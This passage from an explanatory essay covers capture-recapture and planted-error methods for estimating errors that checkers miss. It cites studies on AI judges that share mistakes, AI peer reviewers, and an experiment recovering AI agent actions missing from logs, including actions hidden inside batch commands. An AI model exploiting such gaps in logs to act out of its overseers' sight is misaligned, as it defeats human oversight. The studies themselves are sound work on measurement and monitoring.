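For two inspectors, the estimator in the second row is Lincoln-Petersen. Its median shortfall of 45 percent is a little worse than the 39 percent in the running example (245 instead of 400), so the error in that made-up case is not unusually large. The formula gave no estimate for 27 of the 139 pairs because the two inspectors had no finds in common.

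Briand and colleagues were surprised that, with two inspectors, the crudest of these three estimators did better than the other two. It did better partly because its estimate for two lists, (n1 + n2)² / 4m, is larger than n1 × n2 / m whenever the inspectors find different numbers of defects, and the excess offsets some of the shortfall.

The simplest jackknife estimate is the number of defects found plus a fraction (t − 1)/t of those that exactly one of the t inspectors found. With two inspectors the fraction is one half, so the estimate can never exceed one and a half times the number the pair found. It is therefore much too low when the pair has missed most of the defects. In the running example, the simple jackknife gives 276 for two checkers and 286 for three, which are both closer than 245 to the 300 catchable fabrications but still too low.

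Briand and colleagues considered a median error above 20 percent too large for practical use, and concluded that no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the estimators that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others did best, and Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife. Chao's estimators often had smaller median errors, but their estimates were sometimes far too high. The worst estimate from any team of three was fifteen times the true number. Documents with more defects produced fewer extreme estimates, but the median error hardly changed beyond about twelve defects.

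These results rest on fewer independent observations than there are teams, because the teams share readers and the eight versions come from four documents. The tests also favored the method in two ways. First, there were no false alarms, since the defects were known in advance and two people reconciled the inspectors' descriptions. Second, the "true" total left out any defects that no one ever discovered, so the real shortfall may have been larger.

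Estimates that usually come out too low can be scaled up by the shortfall measured on past documents. If past estimates were 52 percent too low, for example, the next one would be multiplied by 1/0.48, or about 2.1. When Briand and colleagues tried this, the median error moved close to zero, but the estimates became more variable. Multiplying an estimate by 2.1 multiplies its variance by more than 4, and in their data the variance for pairs using the jackknife increased 3.7-fold on average. Estimates that had been far too low often stayed that way after scaling, while those that had been nearly right became too high. A correction learned from reviews of depression could fail in the same way on reviews of body dysmorphic disorder if checkers miss a different share of the fabrications there.

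Other experiments mostly found the same bias. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people look for 38 spelling and grammar mistakes planted in text, a task closer to checking prose than reading specifications is. The plain estimates were too low. The researchers then split the mistakes into those many readers had found and those few had found, and made a separate estimate for each group. One dividing line between the groups reduced the shortfall, but another produced an overestimate. Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, used past inspections to choose the dividing line and got better results on computer code.

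In that code experiment, the standard estimator was consistently too high. The inspectors had found nearly all the defects, and an estimate can't be lower than the number already found, so most of the possible error was upward. Overlap estimates therefore do the least harm when the checkers have already caught almost everything, but the people relying on the checkers don't know whether they have.

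Because capture-recapture estimates were occasionally far off, Briand, El Emam and Freimut tested a graphical alternative in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*. It ranks the defects by how many inspectors found each one, fits a falling curve, and extends the curve until it drops below half an inspector, which gives the estimated total. This method also made some large errors. In one inspection the team had found 13 of 15 defects, each at least twice, so the curve was still high at its last point and the extension ran far past 15. A rule for choosing between the curve and capture-recapture avoided extreme errors on the NASA satellite documents but was no more accurate on average.

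*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a 2004 review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, reports that most evaluations had recommended the jackknife, and calls for experience of using the method in practice. Briand and colleagues mention a study of a much simpler approach, in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found. Their median error was zero. Software inspectors may know from experience how much they tend to miss, but someone checking citations in an unfamiliar field has had less chance to learn this.

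### Actions missing from an AI agent's logs

A more recent test by Theodoro produced much better estimates, and its data show why. AI agents make software calls that change a record or send a message, and their operators reconstruct what happened from logs, which sometimes lose entries. An action that appears in no log is like a fabrication that every checker missed. Theodoro had a server keep a complete ledger of actions, hidden from the estimator, so each estimate could be compared with the true count.

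In the main experiment, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions per run. Each action could leave a trace in three places: the programs' own activity records, the access logs of the servers that received the calls, and the final state of the system, including its sent messages. The activity records and access logs reached storage through two relay programs, which Theodoro shut down together for 15 to 45 seconds. The outages did not affect the final state, but it showed neither change if the agent changed a record and later changed it back. The final state missed about 40 percent of all actions.

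The estimator merged the activity records and access logs into one list, then compared that list with the final state using the Lincoln-Petersen formula. About 22 actions per run were missing from all three sources, and the estimate's median error was about 4 actions. The estimate's 95 percent interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs.

Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of timing or recording faults, mostly when the laptop running the experiment had gone to sleep or was low on battery. In the remaining 277 runs, the interval contained the true count 269 times, giving a lower confidence limit of 94 percent on the success rate. This met the criterion set beforehand, which required confidence that the success rate was at least 90 percent. If all 23 excluded runs count as failures, the success rate is 90 percent (269 of 300) and the lower limit is 86 percent, which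 does not meet the criterion. However, 20 of the excluded runs had left complete records, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of them, so the exclusions probably did little to inflate the success rate.

When the estimate used only the activity records and access logs, without the final state, its interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. About 56 actions per run were missing from both logs, and the estimate was too low by 54 on average. The outages had hit both logs at once, so the surviving entries overlapped heavily, and the formula gives a near-zero estimate of missing actions when overlap is that high.

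The final state corrected the estimate because it met the equal-chance condition almost exactly. Over all runs, it showed 59.6 percent of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4 percent of the others. The odds ratio between the merged logs and the final state, where 1 means independence, had a median of 1.04 across runs and was between 0.83 and 1.29 in half of them. For the two checkers in the running example, the odds ratio is 9.9.

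That near-independence came partly from the design. The final state showed 44 percent of the actions from the first fifth of a session but 81 percent of those from the last fifth, because later actions had less time to be undone. Theodoro staggered the sessions' start times, so each outage hit some sessions early and others late. If an outage had wiped out only the first fifth of every session, the estimate would have been too low by about 0.3 actions for each action lost.

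Chapman's formula, applied to the same two lists, was about as accurate as the more elaborate estimator, with a median error of 4.0 actions compared with 3.9. Its interval contained the true count less often (in 250 runs) because the formula doesn't account for actions being lost in batches.

### When the loss depends on the action

In other experiments, Theodoro simulated deleting entries from complete logs so that the equal-chance condition could be broken on purpose. When entries were lost at random, the 95 percent interval contained the true count about 95 percent of the time and averaged 39 actions wide. Theodoro then raised the loss rate for the kinds of action that the final state could not show. With a tenth more loss on those actions, the interval contained the true count 65 percent of the time. With a fifth more, it did so 18.7 percent of the time (25 percent in a repeat with other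 random draws), yet it was barely wider than before and nothing in the output indicated a problem. With four-fifths more, it contained the true count 91 percent of the time, but only because it had grown to about 1,900 actions wide.

Checkers with shared ignorance create the same pattern, because they tend to miss the same fabrications. The dependence in the simulation was milder, however. A fifth more loss was enough to make the interval unreliable, whereas each checker in the running example misses unfamiliar fabrications four times as often as familiar ones.

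The ordinary interval was also less reliable when losses came in blocks. When the simulation removed 12 consecutive actions at a time, that interval contained the true count 56 percent of the time. An interval that allowed for differences between sessions contained it 95 percent of the time, but was 2.5 to 3 times as wide. A reader who skims a whole chapter would cause a similar problem, and recording the finds by chapter would at least show the unevenness.

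The comparison between logs and checkers has limits. An outage removes a log entry regardless of what the action was, whereas a checker misses a fabrication because of its content. Theodoro's actions also carried exact identifiers, and the logs contained no invented actions, so there were no false alarms. An engineer can examine a system's design to see which logs depend on the same relay and which actions leave no trace, but nobody has a comparable plan of what a human reader or a language model does not know. Theodoro lists six conditions to check against the system's design, because the estimate cannot show whether they hold.

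Even with such a plan, a gap can go unnoticed. In one experiment, the agent could run many operations through a single batch command, and the logs recorded the command but not the operations inside it. The agent ran 86 percent of its actions through that command. The interval's success rate fell to 76 percent, and to 20 percent with a second model. This happened even though the final state still showed some of those operations, whereas an uncatchable fabrication would not appear on any list.

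### Text searches compared with a compiler's record

The test on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis isolates another source of error, false alarms. Takamatsu and colleagues drew 1,000 modules at random from the 47,780 in a consolidated version of the proof and counted which definitions each module used. The compiler, the program that processes the proof for checking, had recorded every use that remained in the finished code. That record was both the first list and the answer key. The second list came from a text search of the source files.

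A simple search that matched only the last parts of a name was compared with one that also identified which part of the project the name referred to. Uses of definitions from other files were counted separately from uses within the same file.

| Search | Uses counted | Catch rate | Precision | Estimate divided by true count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | From other files | 16% | 82% | 1.22 |
| More careful | From other files | 45% | 87% | 1.14 |
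| Simple | Within the same file | 97% | 97% | 1.03 |
| More careful | Within the same file | 70% | 97% | 1.03 |

The two searches within the same file had very different catch rates but the same small error, as follows from the algebra when one list is complete. The simple search proposed 2,679 false uses from other files, which raised the estimate by about 16,600. It caught only about one real use in six, so the formula counted every entry on its list, true or false, as about six uses. A checker who catches few fabrications can likewise inflate an estimate greatly with a modest number of unconfirmed flags.

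Because one list was complete, the experiment did not test the harder case in which both lists have gaps. Takamatsu and colleagues leave a comparison of the two text searches for future work. In that comparison, both searches would miss the uses that the compiler creates itself, because these have no name in the source text. The more careful search missed 40,949 of 74,660 uses from other files, but it is unknown how many of those no text search could have found.

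Their earlier study of mathematics textbooks compared two incomplete lists, and its estimate was probably too high rather than too low. One program found citations of theorems by number or label, and another found them by name. Only 21 percent of the citations found by label were also found by name, partly because an author usually cites a theorem one way or the other. That small overlap raises the estimate, as with the lawyer and the doctor, and false matches raise it further. The researchers had no answer key, so they could not say how large the error was.

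The Riemann project also shows the risk of relying on a search that finds nothing. One of the researchers removed eight definitions after a text search found no remaining uses. The search had skipped names that came after a dot, and six of the definitions were still in use. Removing them broke the build, so a second change restored them three minutes later. A compiler exposes such a mistake at once, but an unnoticed fabrication in a report may never cause a visible failure.

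### AI models as the checkers

Few people have tried capture-recapture on the findings of AI checkers. Theodoro cites two attempts, both from 2026. Daishiro Hirashima's VSAT estimates the completeness of a language model's security audit of a web application, treating each of several "lenses" as a separate search. If the lenses are designed to find different kinds of flaw, their lists will overlap less than independent lists would, and the estimated total number of flaws will be too high.

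The other attempt is Parit Kansal's count of label errors, mentioned earlier. Its intervals were valid but too wide to be useful. An estimate can be valid without being informative. In Theodoro's main experiment, for example, the statement "there were at least as many actions as the records show" was true in every run but put no limit on how many were missing.

Whether overlap between AI checkers is informative depends on whether they miss the same things. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has the most detailed recent evidence. The researchers gave five models 5,003 grading decisions on student essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other text, and compared the verdicts with human labels. Two of the models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, while the other three are ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek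 that reason before they answer. The researchers had thought that such different designs might lead to different mistakes.

The 218 repeated errors mentioned earlier come from 252 verdicts that the three language models gave on the Decider's 12 most confident errors in each of seven datasets. The expected number, 120.7, is based on how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and the same correct label, so it already allows for a general habit such as marking too harshly. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models repeated the error in 242 of 252 verdicts, when about 127 were expected.

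With the stronger, more expensive model from each of the three companies, the share of repeated errors was still 80 percent for the Decider and 95 percent for Jev, far above the expected 48 and 52 percent. Asking the models for more reasoning made little difference. No panel that combined the models' verdicts was clearly more accurate than its best single member.

Some of these repeated "errors" may not be errors, because in the datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. An essay's score is partly a matter of opinion, unlike the existence of a cited book. The sample also contains only the most confident errors, which other models may be especially likely to share. Still, the models repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous, and across all of Jev's errors the excess was 9 to 34 percentage points, depending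 on the dataset.

The task most similar to flagging a fabrication came from a dataset of health conversations, where the models decided whether a chatbot's reply met a stated criterion. On this task, the language models repeated 44 percent of the Decider's most confident errors, when 25 percent were expected. The dependence was weaker than in the seven datasets combined, but still substantial.

The paper also summarises two studies from 2025 with similar findings. Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. If that holds for fabrications, better checkers would catch more of them, but the overlap between their lists would give a less reliable estimate of how many they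 still miss.

### Choosing checkers that fail differently

These grading results give a rough idea of how much shared mistakes could matter if we treat a repeated wrong verdict as a shared miss. The Decider's figures then correspond to an odds ratio of about 7 on the seven datasets together and about 2.4 on the health conversations. For the lists in the running example, the formula's estimate of 17 missed fabrications would rise to about 42 with a ratio of 2.4 and 122 with a ratio of 7. The grading task is too different to use these ratios as correction factors, but they show that an estimate that assumes independence could leave out most of the misses.

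Using several models still helps to find fabrications. Five checkers like those in the running example would together find about 267 of the 400, compared with 180 for one. To estimate the total, however, it is safer to merge the models' finds into one list, as Theodoro did with the two logs, and compare it with the results of a search that uses different information. For citations, that search could be a catalogue lookup, because a catalogue would not list an invented book even if it sounded plausible enough for a reader or a model to accept.

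Suppose that such a lookup found half of the fabrications of every kind in the running example, including those that neither original checker could recognise. It would find 200, including 114 of the 228 on the two checkers' merged list. The estimate would be 228 × 200 / 114 = 400, which is correct even though the lookup missed half of the fabrications. Now suppose that it could find none of the 100 that neither checker could recognise, because they were interviews that no catalogue lists. It would find 150, with the same 114 in common, and the estimate would be 300.

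## Planted errors and the catch rates they reveal

The planted-error method needs only one checker, who reads the text without seeing the list of planted errors, whereas an overlap estimate needs at least two searches that miss different things. Harlan Mills, a mathematician at IBM, proposed the method for computer programs in the early 1970s. He reasoned that if testers find most of the bugs a colleague has planted, they have probably found most of the accidental ones too. Programmers call the practice error seeding. The underlying idea goes back to at least 1964, when Donald Broadbent discussed it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors in a passage that Schwaninger and Wales point to in *One year later*.

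### From planted errors to a total

Let S be the number of planted errors, s the number of those that the checker finds, and n the number of real errors that the checker finds. The catch rate is then about s/S, and:

estimated total of real errors = n ÷ (s / S) = n × S / s

This is the Lincoln-Petersen formula again, with the planted errors as the marked fish. Unlike with fish, nobody has to catch these errors before marking them, so they can include a kind of fabrication that no checker has ever caught. For example, someone who plants an invented interview "held on file" knows that it never took place, even if no reader could tell.

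The drawback is that hatchery fish may not behave like wild ones. For large samples:

estimate / true total = catch rate on real errors / catch rate on planted errors

The estimate is therefore right only if the planted errors are, on average, as hard to catch as the real ones. If someone plants 100 fabrications in the running example, where one checker catches 180 of the 400 real ones, the estimate depends entirely on which fabrications they plant.

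| The 100 planted fabrications | Plants caught | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All familiar | 80 | 225 |
| Two-thirds familiar, one-third unfamiliar | 60 | 300 |
| The true mix: half familiar, a quarter unfamiliar, a quarter uncatchable | 45 | 400 |
| Half uncatchable, the rest two-thirds familiar and one-third unfamiliar | 30 | 600 |

The checker has done the same work on the same real fabrications in every row. With familiar plants, the estimate is 180/0.8 = 225, the same wrong answer as in the first section. It also looks more precise than the right answer, 400, because chance would typically move it by about 14 either way, compared with about 35 for the 400.

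The estimate in the second row reaches only 300, the number of catchable fabrications, which was also the limit for the overlap methods. Planting can exceed that limit, but only if the planted errors include uncatchable ones in the right proportion. Too many of them produce an overestimate, as in the last row. Nobody knows the right proportion in advance, because it depends on the fabrications we are trying to count.

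People who plant errors are also limited by what they know. Someone who has never read the literature on body dysmorphic disorder will struggle to invent a reference that a specialist would believe, and will find it easier to write a false claim about a subject the checkers also know. Reusing genuine fabrications from earlier documents would make the plants more realistic. The experimenters in the NASA inspections similarly put back defects that the original writers had made. But a fabrication can be reused only if somebody caught it, so the plants would again exclude fabrications that checkers can't catch.

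### AI reviewers and planted errors in scientific papers

Most recent experiments of this kind test AI systems that review scientific papers. The planted errors are mainly wrong formulas, wrong figures and missing information. Few are invented sources, so these catch rates are only a rough guide to how well the same systems would catch fabrications.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) listed 62 kinds of error found in psychology papers and, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, planted ten errors in each of ten published papers. Litvak had to discard this first set because the errors were so basic that the language models quickly reached the maximum score. Anyone who had put that catch rate into the formula would have concluded that AI reviewers miss almost nothing.

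Litvak also deleted text for later versions, including a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis required and a sentence in another paper explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors in the final set, and the weakest, a paid service called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements that the study was pre-registered and that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without those statements, a careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had tried several analyses and published the one that gave the result they wanted, but no system flagged this possibility.

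Seven in 100 errors escaped all eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard. If the systems had missed errors independently, and every error had been equally hard, fewer than one in 5,000 would have. Some errors were much harder than others for every system, and the experiment revealed the ones that all eleven missed only because Litvak knew they were there.

The 71 percent figure applies to this set of errors, which Litvak kept revising until it was hard enough. Real papers may contain a different mix of errors. A language model decided which review comments matched which planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions by hand.

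The formula also cannot turn the 71 percent catch rate into a count of the papers' own errors, because nobody checked whether GPT-5.5's other comments were right. It made 512 comments on the ten papers, of which about 440 concerned something other than a planted error. The estimate could be anywhere from zero, if none of those 440 identified a genuine error, to about 620, if all of them did.

### A separate multiplier for each kind of error

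Litvak suggests a way to correct for an unrepresentative mix. Measure the catch rate separately for each kind of error, then multiply the number of real errors found of that kind by one divided by its catch rate. If reviewers catch only 10 percent of some kind, each one they find stands for ten. (Litvak calls the multiplier the inverse of the false negative rate, but the example uses the inverse of the catch rate, which is the correct one.)

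In the running example, this gives 160/0.8 = 200 familiar fabrications and 20/0.2 = 100 unfamiliar ones, regardless of how many errors of each kind were planted. For the uncatchable kind it gives 0/0, which could be any number. Litvak acknowledges that the method fails when no system can catch a kind of error, and concludes that it probably won't work yet.

Dividing the number of errors found by the catch rate gives an unreliable estimate of the total when the catch rate is low. If a checker finds one of ten planted errors of a certain kind, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 percent, so the multiplier (one divided by the catch rate) could be anything from about 2 to 400. Litvak's 100 planted errors cover 62 kinds, which is fewer than two per kind on average. The multiplier also magnifies false alarms.

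Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, collected enough information to carry the calculation through, although they did not do so themselves. They built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers, where it flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. People examined 316 of its flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83 percent. To measure the catch rate, the researchers took five papers that members of the team had co-written, made three altered copies of each and put six mistakes into every copy. The checker caught 60 percent of the 90 planted mistakes. That gives:

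4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60 = about 6.5 mistakes per paper

On this estimate, the checker missed about 2.6 real mistakes in an average paper. It caught 67 percent of the planted mistakes in mathematics, 62 percent in tables and figures, 56 percent in text and 54 percent in cross-references. Because these rates are close together, using a separate multiplier for each type, and assuming the same precision for all four, lowers the estimated total only to about 6.3 mistakes per paper. Both estimates would still be too low if the planted mistakes were easier to catch than the real ones within every type, which is possible because each type is broad enough to include both easy and hard mistakes.

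Allowing only for sampling error, the catch rate could be between about 50 and 70 percent, and the estimate between 5.5 and 7.8. The small number of source papers, only five, adds uncertainty, as does the precision figure, which comes from 60 papers chosen because the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in each.

Bianchi and colleagues also report that flagged mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, which they interpret as a growing number of errors. But they did not measure the catch rate separately for each year, and a rise in the checker's catch rate from 45 to 70 percent would produce the same trend even if the number of mistakes per paper stayed the same. Planting the same mistakes in papers from different years could help separate the two explanations.

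### Severity and familiarity

Grading planted errors by difficulty at least shows how much the catch rate depends on difficulty. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They used four types of error, each at three levels of severity. A subtle citation error slightly misquoted a value from the cited paper, a clear one credited the paper with the wrong method, and a blatant one reversed its conclusion. Twelve systems reviewed the altered papers, along with clean copies to measure false alarms.

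Nearly every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. The three strongest caught between 57 and 73 percent of the subtle errors. The two weakest were small models trained on peer reviews or to detect errors in papers. They missed nearly everything, even blatant errors like percentages that added up to more than 100.

The instructions mattered almost as much as the model. Using the same model and tools, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code caught 29 percent of the astrophysics errors when the researchers simply asked it for a referee report, and 61 percent when they gave it detailed instructions for checking. A model's catch rate under one prompt therefore can't be assumed to hold under another.

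Of the planted errors, the citation errors are the closest to fabrications. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, had to retrieve and read the cited papers. Claude Code could have retrieved them too, but in the astrophysics runs it never did and worked from memory instead.

| System, with detailed instructions | Citation errors caught, astrophysics | Citation errors caught, machine learning |
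|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 27% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 60% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 53% |

Without retrieval, the catch rates for machine learning were at least twice those for astrophysics. Making retrieval compulsory barely changed the rate. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models already know much of the machine-learning literature and can recognise an error in it without opening the source. The running example has the same pattern.

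However, part of the difference may come from the planted errors themselves, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for astrophysics and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for machine learning. By the researchers' count, general knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. They also report that, among errors that seemed to require the source, the models still caught more in machine learning, which supports their explanation. Still, a fairer test would have one writer produce the errors for both fields.

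### People as checkers

Planted errors have a longer history in tests of human reviewers. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, the reviewers found about 30 percent of the major errors: 2.58 of the nine in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

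Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not reject the paper. Some reviewers took a short training course between papers, but it made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and found that training may slightly improve error detection.

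Physicians who check AI drafts have done about as badly. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages and could edit them before "sending" them. Four of the replies each contained a serious error: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

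Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and that between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 20 percent of the physicians therefore edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so an edited draft is weak evidence that somebody has checked it properly. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one physician corrected all four, although 90 percent said they found the drafts trustworthy.

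Four errors are too few to give a catch rate for medical drafts in general, but the experiment does show that professional knowledge was not enough. Primary care physicians deal with these subjects regularly, so the errors should have counted as familiar.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people notice when an AI evaluation is wrong. The researchers' system scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from factual accuracy to pacing. They then replaced some of its scores with false ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale. Twelve people with teaching experience scored the videos themselves after watching them, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed. The participants had been told that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

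The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the false scores and 10 percent of the correct ones. Disagreeing with a false score counts as catching it, and the experts caught 29 percent of those that were two points off, 41 percent of those three points off and 55 percent of those four points off.

Because fabrications are rare in most text, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent can produce more false flags than correct ones. In the running example, a checker with the same rates would catch 176 of the 400 fabrications and also flag 960 of the 9,600 sound passages. If nobody confirmed the flags, dividing all 1,136 by the catch rate of 0.44 would give an estimate of about 2,600 fabrications.

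Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that the experts could verify from the video itself. This makes the test fairer to the experts, but the 44 percent catch rate applies only to errors of that kind. One of the videos happened to contain a real error that required outside knowledge to catch. Its narration said that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of meiosis, but they do so earlier. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, although one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake.

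### Effort, expectations and what others have recorded

The same checker can have very different catch rates on the same errors, depending on how many figures it looks up. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, each with nine figures taken from the filings of three companies. Some briefs contained one wrong figure. The model could look up the original numbers one line at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. The model caught none of the wrong figures with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and 100 percent with nine.

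When the reviewer could choose how much to check, it checked more when told to expect more errors. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking every line therefore took 27 minutes, which would save time on average if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer truthfully that the error rate was 2 percent, it made no lookups in three-quarters of its reviews. At 10 percent and above, it checked every line in every review.

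Lijo then told the reviewer that the error rate was 3 percent when it was 30 percent. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Since 30 percent of the briefs were faulty, its catch rate had fallen from 100 to 25 percent. It still corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so its ability to recognise an error was unchanged. Warning it that the 3 percent rate was unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

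This was one model following costs written into its instructions, so people may not respond in the same all-or-nothing way. But a planted-error test can fail for the same reason. Checkers who know the test material is full of errors will probably check it more thoroughly than ordinary work, so their catch rate on the test will be higher than on ordinary work.

A lookup also works only if someone has recorded the fact elsewhere. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) studied how to find wrong numbers in databases that AI systems compile from scientific papers. They created an artificial literature with about 1,300 reported values for 400 materials and made 15 percent of the values wrong. Just over half the materials appeared in only one report.

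One of their checks compared each value with other reports on the same material. It caught 58 percent of the errors overall, but 86 percent for materials with more than ten reports and none for materials with one or two. Someone who tested this check by planting errors only among the most-reported materials would use 86 percent in the formula and estimate only about two-thirds of the actual number of errors.

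Adding checks based on physical laws and on a model's predictions raised the overall catch rate to 81 percent. These checks don't require other reports of the same value, so the combination still caught 75 to 79 percent of the errors for materials with one or two reports. It caught every error of unit or scale but only 68 percent of the invented values, which Manoj and colleagues had drawn from the normal range for the property. They point out that the exact percentages depend on how they built the artificial data. The weakness on invented values probably extends beyond this dataset, because a checker has little reason to suspect a number in the normal range.

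Ten errors were planted, one at a time, in real measurements of two crystals. Equations that link the measurements exposed eight of them, including misplaced decimal points and a lost minus sign. The two that went undetected were a 10 percent error and a number copied from a neighbouring cell in a table. Both changed the results by less than the uncertainty of the measurements.

### Planting errors in live work

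All of these experiments used test material, so the checkers may have behaved differently than they would at work. Planting errors in live work avoids that problem but creates others. Airport security has done this the longest. In 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced threat image projection, a system that shows baggage screeners fake X-ray images of guns and other threats. Officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent and keep a record of their responses, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

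*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, explains that the system usually adds a stored image of a prohibited item to the images of 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it added one. If it did, the screener must examine the same bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

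Screeners know they are being tested, but not when. If the planted images look artificial, screeners can tell. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Screeners may also recognise images they have seen before. At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each type of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 threat images, and the airport replaced at least 10 percent of them a year. Over four years, screeners detected a growing share of the planted threats, but the data could not show how much of the improvement came from greater skill and how much from recognising the images.

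The same thing could happen with text. Suppose a checker in the running example learns to recognise the planter's style, and catches 60 of the 100 representative plants instead of 45. The checker is no better at finding real fabrications, but the estimate falls from 400 to 300. Varying the writers, retiring old plants and waiting before telling checkers their results would help.

Removing the plants afterwards matters even more with documents, because an added gun disappears from the screen but a planted citation that nobody removes becomes one more fabrication in the published report. It is safest to plant errors only in a copy and transfer the checker's corrections of real errors to the original. Whoever does this should also recheck the passages around the plants, because a checker who finds a planted error may stop looking for a real one beside it. Zubeldia and colleagues found that a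 severe error nearby did not measurably change the chance of catching another, but they had no copies with only one error, so they could not test whether the mere presence of other errors mattered.

Planted errors also change how alert people are. Several studies have found that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, and real bombs are extremely rare at airports. Threat image projection is used partly to counteract this by giving screeners something to find. Biro and colleagues suspected that their physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Yet 4 of the 18 drafts were faulty, probably a much higher rate than in everyday use.

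If knowing about the planted errors makes a checker more alert, the estimate can still be accurate for the text that contains them. Suppose this knowledge raises the checker's catch rate in the running example from 80 to 90 percent on familiar fabrications and from 20 to 40 percent on unfamiliar ones. The checker now catches 220 real fabrications and 55 of 100 representative plants, so the estimated total is still 220/0.55 = 400, but the number missed falls to 180. If the organisation stops planting errors and the checker relaxes, the catch rate will return to its old level, and estimates for later documents that use the 55 percent measured during the test will be too low.

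The number of planted items a test needs depends on its purpose. At the European airport, distinguishing better screeners from worse ones with a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum, took between 93 and 189 planted threats per screener over six months. A reliability of 0.9 took between 357 and 728. The number rose as detection improved, because the screeners' scores bunched together near the top. Someone checking a single report could not add that many errors without making the text absurd, but could spread them over many documents, as airports spread planted threats over thousands of bags.

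Airports use the results to compare and train screeners, not to estimate how many weapons get through. The formula would be of little use for that, because it divides the number of real finds by the catch rate. If screeners find no real bombs, the estimate is zero whatever the catch rate. An organisation whose checkers have found no fabrications has the same problem. Its planted errors may show that the checkers would have caught half of any fabrications, but if there were only a few, they could still have missed them all.

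Regular planting can also create a false sense of security. Screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it has not added one. Airports therefore also run covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. At the airport in the study, screeners detected a smaller share of these items than of the projected images.

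## Whether planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones

Every planted-error estimate assumes that a checker catches planted errors at the same rate as real ones. Testing that assumption requires a set of known real errors, and such sets are scarce. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which tests detectors on inserted errors, explains that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and costly to label. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, warns that performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to the mistakes models make on their own.

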